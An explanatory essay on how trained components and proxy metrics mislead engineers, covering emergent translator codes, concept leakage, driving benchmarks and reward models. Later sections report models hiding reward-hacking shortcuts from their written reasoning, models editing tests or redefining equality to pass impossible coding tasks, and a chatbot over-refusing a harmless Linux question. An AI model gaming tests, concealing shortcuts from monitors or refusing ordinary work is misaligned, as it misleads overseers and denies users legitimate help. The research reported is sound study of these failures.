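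One caption described an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The first translator's message was "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The word "man" was missing from the message, but the German translation still correctly mentioned an older man.

In one of the trained systems, "punk" had come to mean "child". The first translator used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions whose human English version contained "child". None of the training data linked the two words, so the translators must have developed this use together.

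Someone checking the English would conclude that the first translator had made a mistake, but changing "punk" back to "child" might make the German worse if the second translator had adapted to "punk". Lee and colleagues did not test this change, which would have shown how much the two models had come to depend on each other.

The models were much smaller than current ones, and their messages would have become even more repetitive if the researchers had not limited the length. Large language models have a much stronger tendency to write ordinary English, which should slow the drift, but a larger model does not improve the outcome loss's ability to distinguish one code from another.

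### Modules that do not find or filter

A neural module network answers a question by running a small program whose steps are trained components called modules. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black", one module should find the dogs, another should keep only the black ones, and a third should count both groups. People can then see from the intermediate results how the system reached its answer.

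Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether the modules did these jobs. Their system judged whether a sentence correctly described a pair of photographs. The researchers gave it the correct program for each sentence, but in the basic version they trained the modules only on whether the final answer was right.

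For 536 examples, annotators drew boxes around the objects each module should have selected. The faithfulness score is higher when a module selects more of the right objects and fewer wrong ones. The highest possible score was 0.89 because the modules could only choose from boxes proposed by an object detector, and some objects had no suitable box.

| System | Correct answers | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
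| Counting module can also see the image | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting module adds up the selections | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counting module allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with separately trained "find" and "filter" modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with the rest of the sentence also hidden from each module | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate module network was also the least faithful. Its counting module received visual features along with the other modules' selections, so it could do some of their work itself. In one example, it correctly counted three objects even though the "find" module's output was meaningless for most of the boxes.

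The simpler counting modules had no access to the image, so a correct count depended on the earlier modules selecting the right objects. This improved faithfulness, but the "find" module could still select the wrong things. Given a sentence about llamas eating, it was supposed to find the llamas in the photograph but selected none of them. The researchers suspect that it was searching for llamas that were eating, because the representation of "llamas" also contained information about the rest of the sentence. Hiding the other words solved the problem in this example.

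The most faithful system was 2.5 points less accurate than the least faithful one. Even then, its intermediate results were more reliable for some objects than for others. The "find" module's average score was 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the dataset, and 0.05 for safety pins.

Making modules more faithful does not always lower the answer score. In a second experiment, Subramanian and colleagues used modules to answer questions about written passages and measured how far each module's selections were from the words people had marked. Adding training labels for some of the modules reduced this error from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

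### Concepts that carry extra information

In 2020 Koh and colleagues described the *concept bottleneck model*, which has two components. The first predicts concepts that people have chosen and labelled, and the second uses only those predictions to decide the answer. For example, a medical system might use motion-sensor data to predict whether a patient's tremors have increased, then use that and other concepts to diagnose Parkinson's disease. A doctor can check the concepts without having to understand the sensor data.

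The first component usually passes on probabilities, called *soft concepts*, instead of yes-or-no answers, called *hard concepts*. Margeloiu and colleagues reported in 2021 that training both components together made the soft concepts carry extra information about the final answer. They suggested training the first component without the final task.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that separate training does not prevent this *leakage*. Their two concepts were whether an image of a handwritten digit showed a four and whether it showed a five. They removed every four and five from the data, so the correct answer for both was always no.

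The researchers trained the concept component first and froze it. They then trained a second component to decide from the two probabilities whether a digit was odd or even. Half the digits were odd, so the true concept labels would have allowed only 50% accuracy, but the second component reached 69%.

It could do this because the probabilities varied with the shape of the digit. A digit that looked a little more like a four received a slightly higher probability of being a four, even when that probability was close to zero. The second component learned to use these differences.

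*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

$$I(y;\hat c\,|\,c)=H(y\,|\,c)-H(y\,|\,\hat c,c),$$

where $y$ is the final answer, $c$ the hard concepts and $\hat c$ the soft ones. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives the reduction in uncertainty about the answer when someone who already knows the hard concepts also learns the probabilities.

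In the digit experiment, the hard concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about whether a digit is odd. With 69% accuracy, the remaining uncertainty can be at most 0.89 bits, so the probabilities must have leaked at least 0.11 bits. The amount could be higher, because the second component may not have used all the available information.

Leakage was worse when Mahinpei and colleagues trained the two components together and left out a concept that the task required. They generated three independent numbers, and the system's task was to predict whether at least two were positive. The system had concepts for the signs of only the first two.

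Those two signs determine the answer when they agree, but half the time they differ, and the answer then depends entirely on the third number. A system using only the two signs could therefore reach an AUC of at most 0.875. (AUC is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case.) The trained system reached 0.999, so its two concept values must also have contained information about the third number.

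The researchers gave the system an unlabelled third value, hoping it would learn to use that value for the missing concept. It did not do so consistently, and information about the third number still appeared in the other two values.

If the predicted probability of increased tremors strongly affected such a system's diagnosis, a doctor could easily think that tremors were the reason, although the number also contained other information. Rounding the probabilities to yes or no removes most of this extra information, but a large enough set of yes-or-no concepts can still leak some. If the results differ between the probabilities and the rounded values, engineers can take that as a sign that their list of concepts may be unsuitable or incomplete.

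### A robot that does not need its instructions

A component can also appear to do its job because the test never requires that job to be done. In a vision-language-action model, the language part is supposed to make the robot follow instructions. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a robot model without instructions and compared it with a version that received them.

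| Simulated tasks | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| Libero Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Libero Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Libero Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Libero Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

On RoboCasa, removing the instructions lowered the score by only 3.2 points. The scenes resembled those in training, and a scene usually revealed the task. A robot that had always closed the drawer in a certain kitchen could close it again without an instruction.

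Libero Goal is different because its tasks share the same objects. In a scene with bowls, a stove and a drawer, the task might be to put a bowl in the drawer or on the stove. The 9.8% success rate is about what a robot would achieve by picking one of the ten tasks at random.

Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with an inequality. Let $\ell$ be the instruction, $a$ the robot's movement and $v$ the camera image. Then

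$$I(\ell;a\,|\,v)\le H(\ell\,|\,v).$$

The left side measures how much the instruction and the movement reveal about each other once the image is known. It cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. If each scene has only one task, that uncertainty is zero, and the model can learn to imitate the recorded movements just as well without using the instruction. With ten equally likely tasks per scene, the limit is 3.3 bits.

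These results show that the ordinary model's success on RoboCasa is very weak evidence that it followed its instructions, though they do not prove that it ignored them. The same kind of model scored 97.4% on Libero Goal with instructions, so it can learn to use language when the training data require it. The results also affect how to read other robot experiments, including the *ScaleVLA* comparison of frozen backbones, which averaged success over four sets of Libero tasks.

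The researchers' remedy compares two predictions of the movement, one from the image alone and one from the image and the instruction. Training favours movements for which

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\,|\,v,\ell)}{p(a\,|\,v)}=\log p(\ell\,|\,a,v)-\log p(\ell\,|\,v)$$

is high. Here $\pi(a|v,\ell)$ is the probability of the movement given both the image and the instruction, and $p(a|v)$ is its probability given only the image. The right side is positive when seeing the movement makes the instruction easier to guess than it was from the image alone. The model estimates these quantities approximately by placing a set of learned inputs before the instruction in one pass and after it in another.

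On SimplerEnv, this raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%. The extra calculation happens only in training, so it does not slow the robot down. But the score counts completed tasks, so better movements could raise it without better use of language.

A more direct test records which object the robot moves toward. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fine-tuned π0 moved its gripper close to the right object in 84.5% of attempts but completed the task in only 30.4%. Here the success rate understated how often the robot had identified the right object.

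### Written reasoning under a penalty

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning works like an interface inside a single model, because earlier text guides what the model writes later. People and monitoring programs also read it to check whether the model is taking shortcuts, such as passing a programming test without solving the problem.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

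During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The penalty would therefore have quadrupled the shortcuts invisible to a reader of the reasoning, without reducing the total.

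In a comparable run, the part of training that applied the penalty had no access to the model's reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less in the other run, although it comes from one small run and the researchers had to infer shortcuts from the solutions.

The mechanism differs slightly from the one in the translation experiment, where training ignored the quality of the English and it deteriorated. In this case, training did score the reasoning, but it rewarded leaving out certain statements, which is easier than giving up a shortcut that increases reward.

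### What it costs to keep messages meaningful

The most direct remedy is to keep some training signal on the interface. Lee and colleagues tried adding two scores to the first translator's reward. A language model scored how plausible the English was, and an image-search model scored how well it matched the captioned photograph.

| Added to the reward | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.38 | 24.51 |
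| Match with the photograph | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Plausible English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both | 23.65 | 27.87 |

The language model in this table was trained on Wikipedia articles. With a language model trained on image captions, using both rewards brought the English score to 26.24, close to its original 27.18.

Rewarding plausible English can produce a fluent message with the wrong meaning. In one example, a translator trained with this reward wrote a readable English sentence about a man in a black jacket but left out the colour, and the German translation left it out too. When training also rewarded a match with the photograph, both the English and the German included "black".

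Both additions also improved the German, so good translations had not required the strange English. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards narrowed the range of languages that training had to search. That explanation fits the difficulty of learning from sampled scores. However, the method needed extra data, namely a photograph for every caption.

Another common remedy penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Let $P$ be the model's probabilities for different messages and $Q$ those of a language model trained on ordinary English. The *KL penalty* is the average of $\log P(m)-\log Q(m)$ over the messages $m$ that the model writes. Subtracting $\beta$ times this penalty from the reward $R$ gives

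$$\mathbb{E}[R]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log Q(m)]+\beta H(P).$$

The middle term is the same reward for plausible English that the translators received, as *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) notes. The last term encourages varied messages. In the paper's experiments, dropping it improved both the task score and the language, but the messages still drifted more than with the paper's own method, which periodically trains a copy of the model to imitate one that has trained on the task.

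A KL penalty can also preserve the style of a message while its content becomes false. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an example from training runs on models not intended for release (non-production runs). With the penalty, the models learned to take shortcuts while their written reasoning described genuine attempts to solve the problem. One plausible reason is that the original model usually described honest work, so the penalty favoured text that did the same.

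Google's remedy is to leave written reasoning out of the penalty. The final reward can still change the reasoning, because some reasoning leads to better answers, but the model no longer gains by hiding a shortcut from whatever grades its text. This gives up a useful training signal. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that rewarding a model partly on its reasoning could make it more capable and better behaved, as long as the optimisation was light.

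### When nobody reads the interface

An interface between components does not have to be human-readable if nobody reads it. Engineers already accept this when they pass internal features from a vision-language model to a robot's action module. Requiring those features to correspond to words could discard details needed to control the robot.

The older experiments give this view some support. A model that Lee and colleagues trained to translate directly from French to German scored 30.73, higher than any system that translated through English. In the photograph experiment, an ordinary model without modules answered 71.7% of the questions correctly, slightly more than the best module network.

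Faithful modules may help a system reuse its parts in new combinations, but they do not always do so. Subramanian and colleagues tested three of their photograph systems on programs that were longer than those used in training or structured differently, and the least faithful system tended to do best. In the written-passage experiment, by contrast, labels for the modules' outputs improved performance. The researchers trained the system on questions involving "largest" and "greater than" and tested it on "smallest" and "less than", and the labels raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3.

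Teams may also need to read an interface later, even if nobody reads it during normal use. After an accident, investigators would want to know whether the perception component failed to detect the cyclist or the planning component failed to act on a correct report. A team that wants to replace one component needs messages that the new one can use. The system that uses "punk" for "child" would probably fail if engineers installed an ordinary English-to-German translator.

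An interface that looks readable but whose meaning has changed is more dangerous for oversight than one that is obviously unreadable, because people are inclined to trust it. Nobody would mistake a list of 4,000 numbers for an explanation, but they might accept a concept labelled "increased tremors" or a fluent account of honest work.

Engineers can check for a private code by giving the messages to a downstream component that did not train with the upstream one. If it does nearly as well as the original, the messages probably have their ordinary meaning. Gou and colleagues' captions passed a test like this, because other language models could use them. But the test would not have caught their captioner writing solutions instead of descriptions, because any language model can copy a solution. Someone has to compare the captions with the photographs to catch that.

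## What if the measure of task success is itself a proxy?

Even when every component does its job, a system can fail its users because its final score rewards the wrong thing. End-to-end training avoids the local losses, but engineers still have to choose a final loss that a program can calculate, so the mismatch moves from the components to the final measurement. Let $R$ be how well the system does its task and $\hat R$ the score the program calculates. Training raises the average of $\hat R$, so any errors in $\hat R$ as a measure of $R$ affect every component.

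### Matching a human driver's path

Many driving models turn camera images directly into a planned path and learn by imitating recorded human drivers. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an objective mismatch between this training and the driving that follows. Let $\pi(s)$ be the model's action in situation $s$, $a^*(s)$ the human's action, and $r$ a score for good driving. In simplified form, the training problem and the designer's problem are

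$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{human}}}\big[\lVert\pi(s)-a^*(s)\rVert^2\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[r(s,\pi(s))\big].$$

The first averages over situations that human drivers reached ($d_{\text{human}}$), and the second over situations that the model reaches by its own driving ($d_\pi$). If a car travelling at 10 metres per second points one degree away from its lane and nothing corrects it, it is 0.7 metres off course after 4 seconds and 3.5 metres off, about the width of a lane, after 20 seconds. Such an error never builds up in an open-loop test.

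Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer a simulated car and compared each model's squared steering error on recordings with its success in reaching destinations. Among the half of the models with the lowest errors, the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.39. Of two models with similar errors, one finished most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way. The magnitude rose to 0.77 when the recordings included views from cameras pointing left and right, which resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course.

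*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that the two kinds of score could even point in opposite directions. The researchers tested planners in nuPlan, a simulator built from real traffic recordings, and gave them perfect information about their surroundings. All scores are out of 100.

| Planner | Match with recorded path | Driving, traffic replayed | Driving, traffic reacts |
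|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open matched the human driver more closely than any other planner, although it used only the centre line of its route and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other vehicles. IDM, a set of rules more than twenty years old, sometimes lost points for choosing a different lane from the human driver, but it stayed on the road.

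*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that nuPlan's reacting traffic follows rules like IDM's, which may favour IDM. This cannot explain much of the gap, because IDM scored almost the same when the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths. A more serious concern is that PDM-Closed picks its path with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's driving score. Its score of 93 shows how well it satisfies that measure, which is only a proxy for good driving.

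### Better scores for recorded driving

The distance between two paths is a crude measure, and researchers have since found better ones. The benchmark NAVSIM takes a planned path of four seconds and checks what would happen if the car followed it. Its original formula is

$$\hat R=N\,D\,\frac{5T+5P+2C}{12}.$$

$N$ falls if the car causes a collision, and $D$ is zero if it leaves the road. $T$ measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap, $P$ measures its progress, and $C$ measures ride comfort.

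*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures with the driving scores of 83 planners in nuPlan. Distance from the human path had almost no correlation with those scores. Scoring a single plan with rules like NAVSIM's gave a correlation of 0.83. Cao and colleagues then added a second test, which checks whether a planner can recover from a small deviation. It used images rendered from positions near where the human driver was four seconds later, and gave the most weight to the positions closest to the end of the planner's own path. Adding this test raised the correlation to 0.89.

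Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, found a similar contrast in published results for systems that drive from sensor data. The rank correlation between NAVSIM scores and simulated driving scores was 0.90 across eight systems. The correlation between distance from the human path and simulated driving scores was −0.36 across seven systems, where −1 would be perfect prediction. The main exception was SafeDrive, which ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth at driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for overcautious, slow driving, but this explanation is doubtful. Two systems that made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM drove better, and the version of the driving score used for the comparison reports slow driving separately.

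A measure that works in one setting may also fail in another. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 variants of a newer model on longer and busier simulated routes. Two error measures had correlated at about 0.65 with success in Codevilla and colleagues' simpler tests. On the new routes, they correlated at 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. A new measure, which gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain, reached 0.69.

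### A simple turn

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence. It tested whether leading driving models could turn at a junction. On NAVSIM, four models' plans succeeded on 86% to 95% of turns under a strict rule. The models then drove through 269 turns in three simulators reconstructed from real recordings, where they were judged more leniently.

| Model | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim turns | Odyssey turns | HUGSIM turns |
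|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

Of the four models, the one with the lowest NAVSIM score was the best at turning in two of the three simulators. A model that drives for itself reaches the junction pointing a few degrees off and then corrects too little. NAVSIM did not detect this problem because all its test images come from the human driver's route or from positions close to it.

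Two experiments support this explanation. Gao and colleagues took 88 turns that three models had passed and rotated the car by four degrees at the entrance to the junction. When they rotated it towards the side that each model handled worse, the models failed 22 of those turns. They also took 71 failed turns and rotated each planned path by the car's heading error. This changed 36 of the failures to passes, while rotations of the same size in a random direction changed only three.

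Scores from interactive simulators are proxies too. Gao and colleagues found that models passed 64% of turns, on average, in the simulator their developers had trained or tested them on, and 36% in the other two. Some of this difference may come from the software that connected the models to unfamiliar simulators, but the researchers checked this for only two models. Overall scores can also hide particular weaknesses. WA-JEPA and garage had the same total score on HUGSIM, although one passed 68% of its turns and the other 51%. HUGSIM adds vehicles, some of which steer at the car, to most of its scenes. A replay of the human's drive scores 0.88 without these vehicles and 0.15 with them.

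The strongest evidence for relying on recorded data comes from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo report on models of one design in many sizes. As training compute increased, both the prediction loss on recordings and the number of failures in simulated driving fell. Only the scale of training varied, so the models probably made similar mistakes in different numbers. The report also counted a drive as a failure if the car made much more or much less progress than the human had, which ties the driving measure to imitation. Comparisons between designs or training methods are less reliable, as Hancock and colleagues found with coupled and insulated training. For six released driving models, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports a rank correlation of at most 0.43 between benchmark results and behaviour near pedestrians at a new site.

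### Three objectives behind a chatbot

Chatbots have a similar problem because nobody can write a formula for a good reply. Developers instead collect pairs of replies, ask people which they prefer, and train a *reward model* to give the preferred reply a higher score. The chatbot, called the *policy*, then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Developers then evaluate the chatbot with other tests, such as exam questions or human ratings.

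Lambert and Calandra treat the reward model, the policy and the evaluation as three parts with separate objectives. The reward model is trained to agree with people about existing pairs of replies, and it reaches only 60% to 75% accuracy on new pairs. The policy is trained to get a high reward. The evaluation measures something else, which neither of the other two parts is trained on. Lambert and Calandra argue that nothing guarantees that a chatbot improves as its reward rises, although developers commonly assume it does and use computing power to look for training runs in which the reward rises steadily. They point to a version of Llama 2 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently confusing a computing term with violence. They support their argument with examples but do not measure how often the reward rises without the chatbot improving.

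High accuracy on pairs does not remove the risk, because training pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highest. Suppose a reward model ranks 100 replies perfectly, except that it puts the worst reply first. It gets 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 98%. Yet a developer who uses it to pick the best of the 100 replies will get the worst one.

Some methods merge the reward model and the policy by training the chatbot directly on the preferred and rejected replies. This removes one possible source of mismatch, but the preferences may still differ from what the evaluation measures and from what users need.

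### Does a more accurate reward model train a better chatbot?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that had not appeared in earlier tests. For most prompts, the reward model had to pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing would give 25%. The best model averaged 84.1%.

These scores were a good guide to how well a reward model would choose among several replies from a chatbot, but a weaker guide to how well it would work in training. Malik and colleagues found that a chatbot could turn out significantly worse if its reward model came from a different family of language models, even when that reward model had a high score. They therefore advise against simply taking the top model on the list. This is another example of entanglement, because the value of a reward model depends on which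 policy learns from it.

A likely reason for the difference is that training changes what the chatbot writes, while choosing among its replies does not. During training, the reward model has to score replies that may be unlike any in its test, much as a driving model reaches positions that no human driver recorded. Training also uses the size of each reward, which accuracy doesn't measure. Malik and colleagues included prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow" to check for this. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green", and both above every wrong answer, would have perfect accuracy but could still train a chatbot to say "red" every time.

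### Passing the tests without doing the task

Language models can pass a programming task's tests without doing what the user asked, even though running tests on finished code seems to be a firmer measure of success. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often this happens. It alters the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written description of the task. In one case, the description implied that a function should return 2, and the altered test required 3. No solution that follows the description can pass the altered tests, so the pass rate measures how often models cheat.

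The models had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of realistic repairs to large programs in which one expected value had changed, and 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with the same kind of change. The table covers a second version of the large-program tasks, in which two tests contradicted each other.

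| Model | Looser instructions | Strict instructions | Strict, with a way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% | much smaller fall |
| o3 | – | 49% | 12% |

In the last column, a model could end the task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. Without that option, it had to submit another attempt after each failure, and this pressure seems to have caused some of the cheating.

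Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also used subtler methods, such as writing code that detected the test, or redefining "equals" so that every comparison returned true. These methods are unlikely to be honest misunderstandings of the task. Making the tests read-only prevented the edits but not the other methods. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

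These models date from 2025, and the tasks were impossible by design, so the rates do not measure how often current models cheat on ordinary work. Even so, they show that passing a test can be weak evidence of completing a task. If developers had used these tests as a training reward, each cheating solution would have earned the full reward, and every component that contributed to it would have received credit.

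### One component, several tasks

When several components depend on one perception model, as the car and pedestrian detectors did, end-to-end training has to combine their losses $L_j$, usually in a weighted sum:

$$L=\sum_j w_jL_j.$$

Suppose a system misses 2% of cars and 6% of pedestrians with version A of its perception model, and 4% of cars and 3% of pedestrians with version B. If pedestrians have weight $w$ and cars $1-w$, the weighted miss rates, in percent, are $2+4w$ for A and $4-w$ for B, so B is better when $w$ is above 0.4. Counting every missed object equally also implies a weight. If the recordings contain ten cars for each pedestrian, $w$ is about 0.09 and A is better. More data would make the four miss rates more precise, but someone would still have to choose $w$ by deciding how much missing a pedestrian matters relative to missing a car.

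Existing scores contain many such decisions. NAVSIM's formula gives progress two and a half times the weight of comfort. Wang and colleagues describe one set of scoring rules for the driving simulator CARLA in which hitting a pedestrian multiplies a route's score by 0.5 and each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7. Two slow-driving penalties multiply the score by 0.49, so they lower it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. Probably nobody intended that comparison, but a model trained on the score would learn from it.

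An average score across skills can also be a poor proxy for success at a particular task. The top reward model in RewardBench 2 scored 77.6% on mathematics, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% despite a lower overall average. A company building a mathematics tutor would have reason to ignore the published ranking.

Reporting the results separately at least makes the choice visible. Codevilla and colleagues recommended using several driving measures after finding a correlation of only 0.44 between how far cars got towards their destinations and how far they drove between infractions. A team could also refuse any update that makes one of the tasks worse. This rule needs no weights, but it would block a change from A to B however much the team cared about pedestrians, so it favours the tasks that the current version already does well.

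### Is an imperfect outcome still the better guide?

Even if task success is a proxy, a defender of end-to-end training can argue that it is usually closer to what people want than a component's score. The driving studies mostly support this. Measures predicted driving performance better as they moved from the distance between paths, to the consequences of a plan, to recovery from a deviation.

Training results also support this. Gao and colleagues began with an open-source lane-keeping model that passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns. Training part of it on recordings of human driving raised this to 51%. They then let it drive in AlpaSim and trained it to return to the human's line from the positions it reached, raising its pass rate to 76%. The two stages together also raised its pass rate from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, although it had trained on neither simulator. Without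 the examples from its own driving, the model passed 9 to 15 percentage points fewer turns in each of the three simulators.

The reply is weaker when systems are trained heavily on the new measure. A correlation across existing systems comes mostly from systems that did not train on that measure, and it may not hold once they do. Gao and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to improve their model further by pushing the car off its line at junctions and training the model to return. The model then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a model that had trained equally long without them. Its ordinary turns did not improve in any simulator, although recovering from a push looks very close to the skill it lacked, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower than the comparison model's. It had learned to find its way back by relying on the navigation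 route, which is not always accurate.

A team can train on its best outcome measure if it reserves another measure that it doesn't use for training or for choosing between versions. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in which traffic reacts to the car. The equivalent for code is to hide some tests until the work is finished and to have someone compare the result with the original request.
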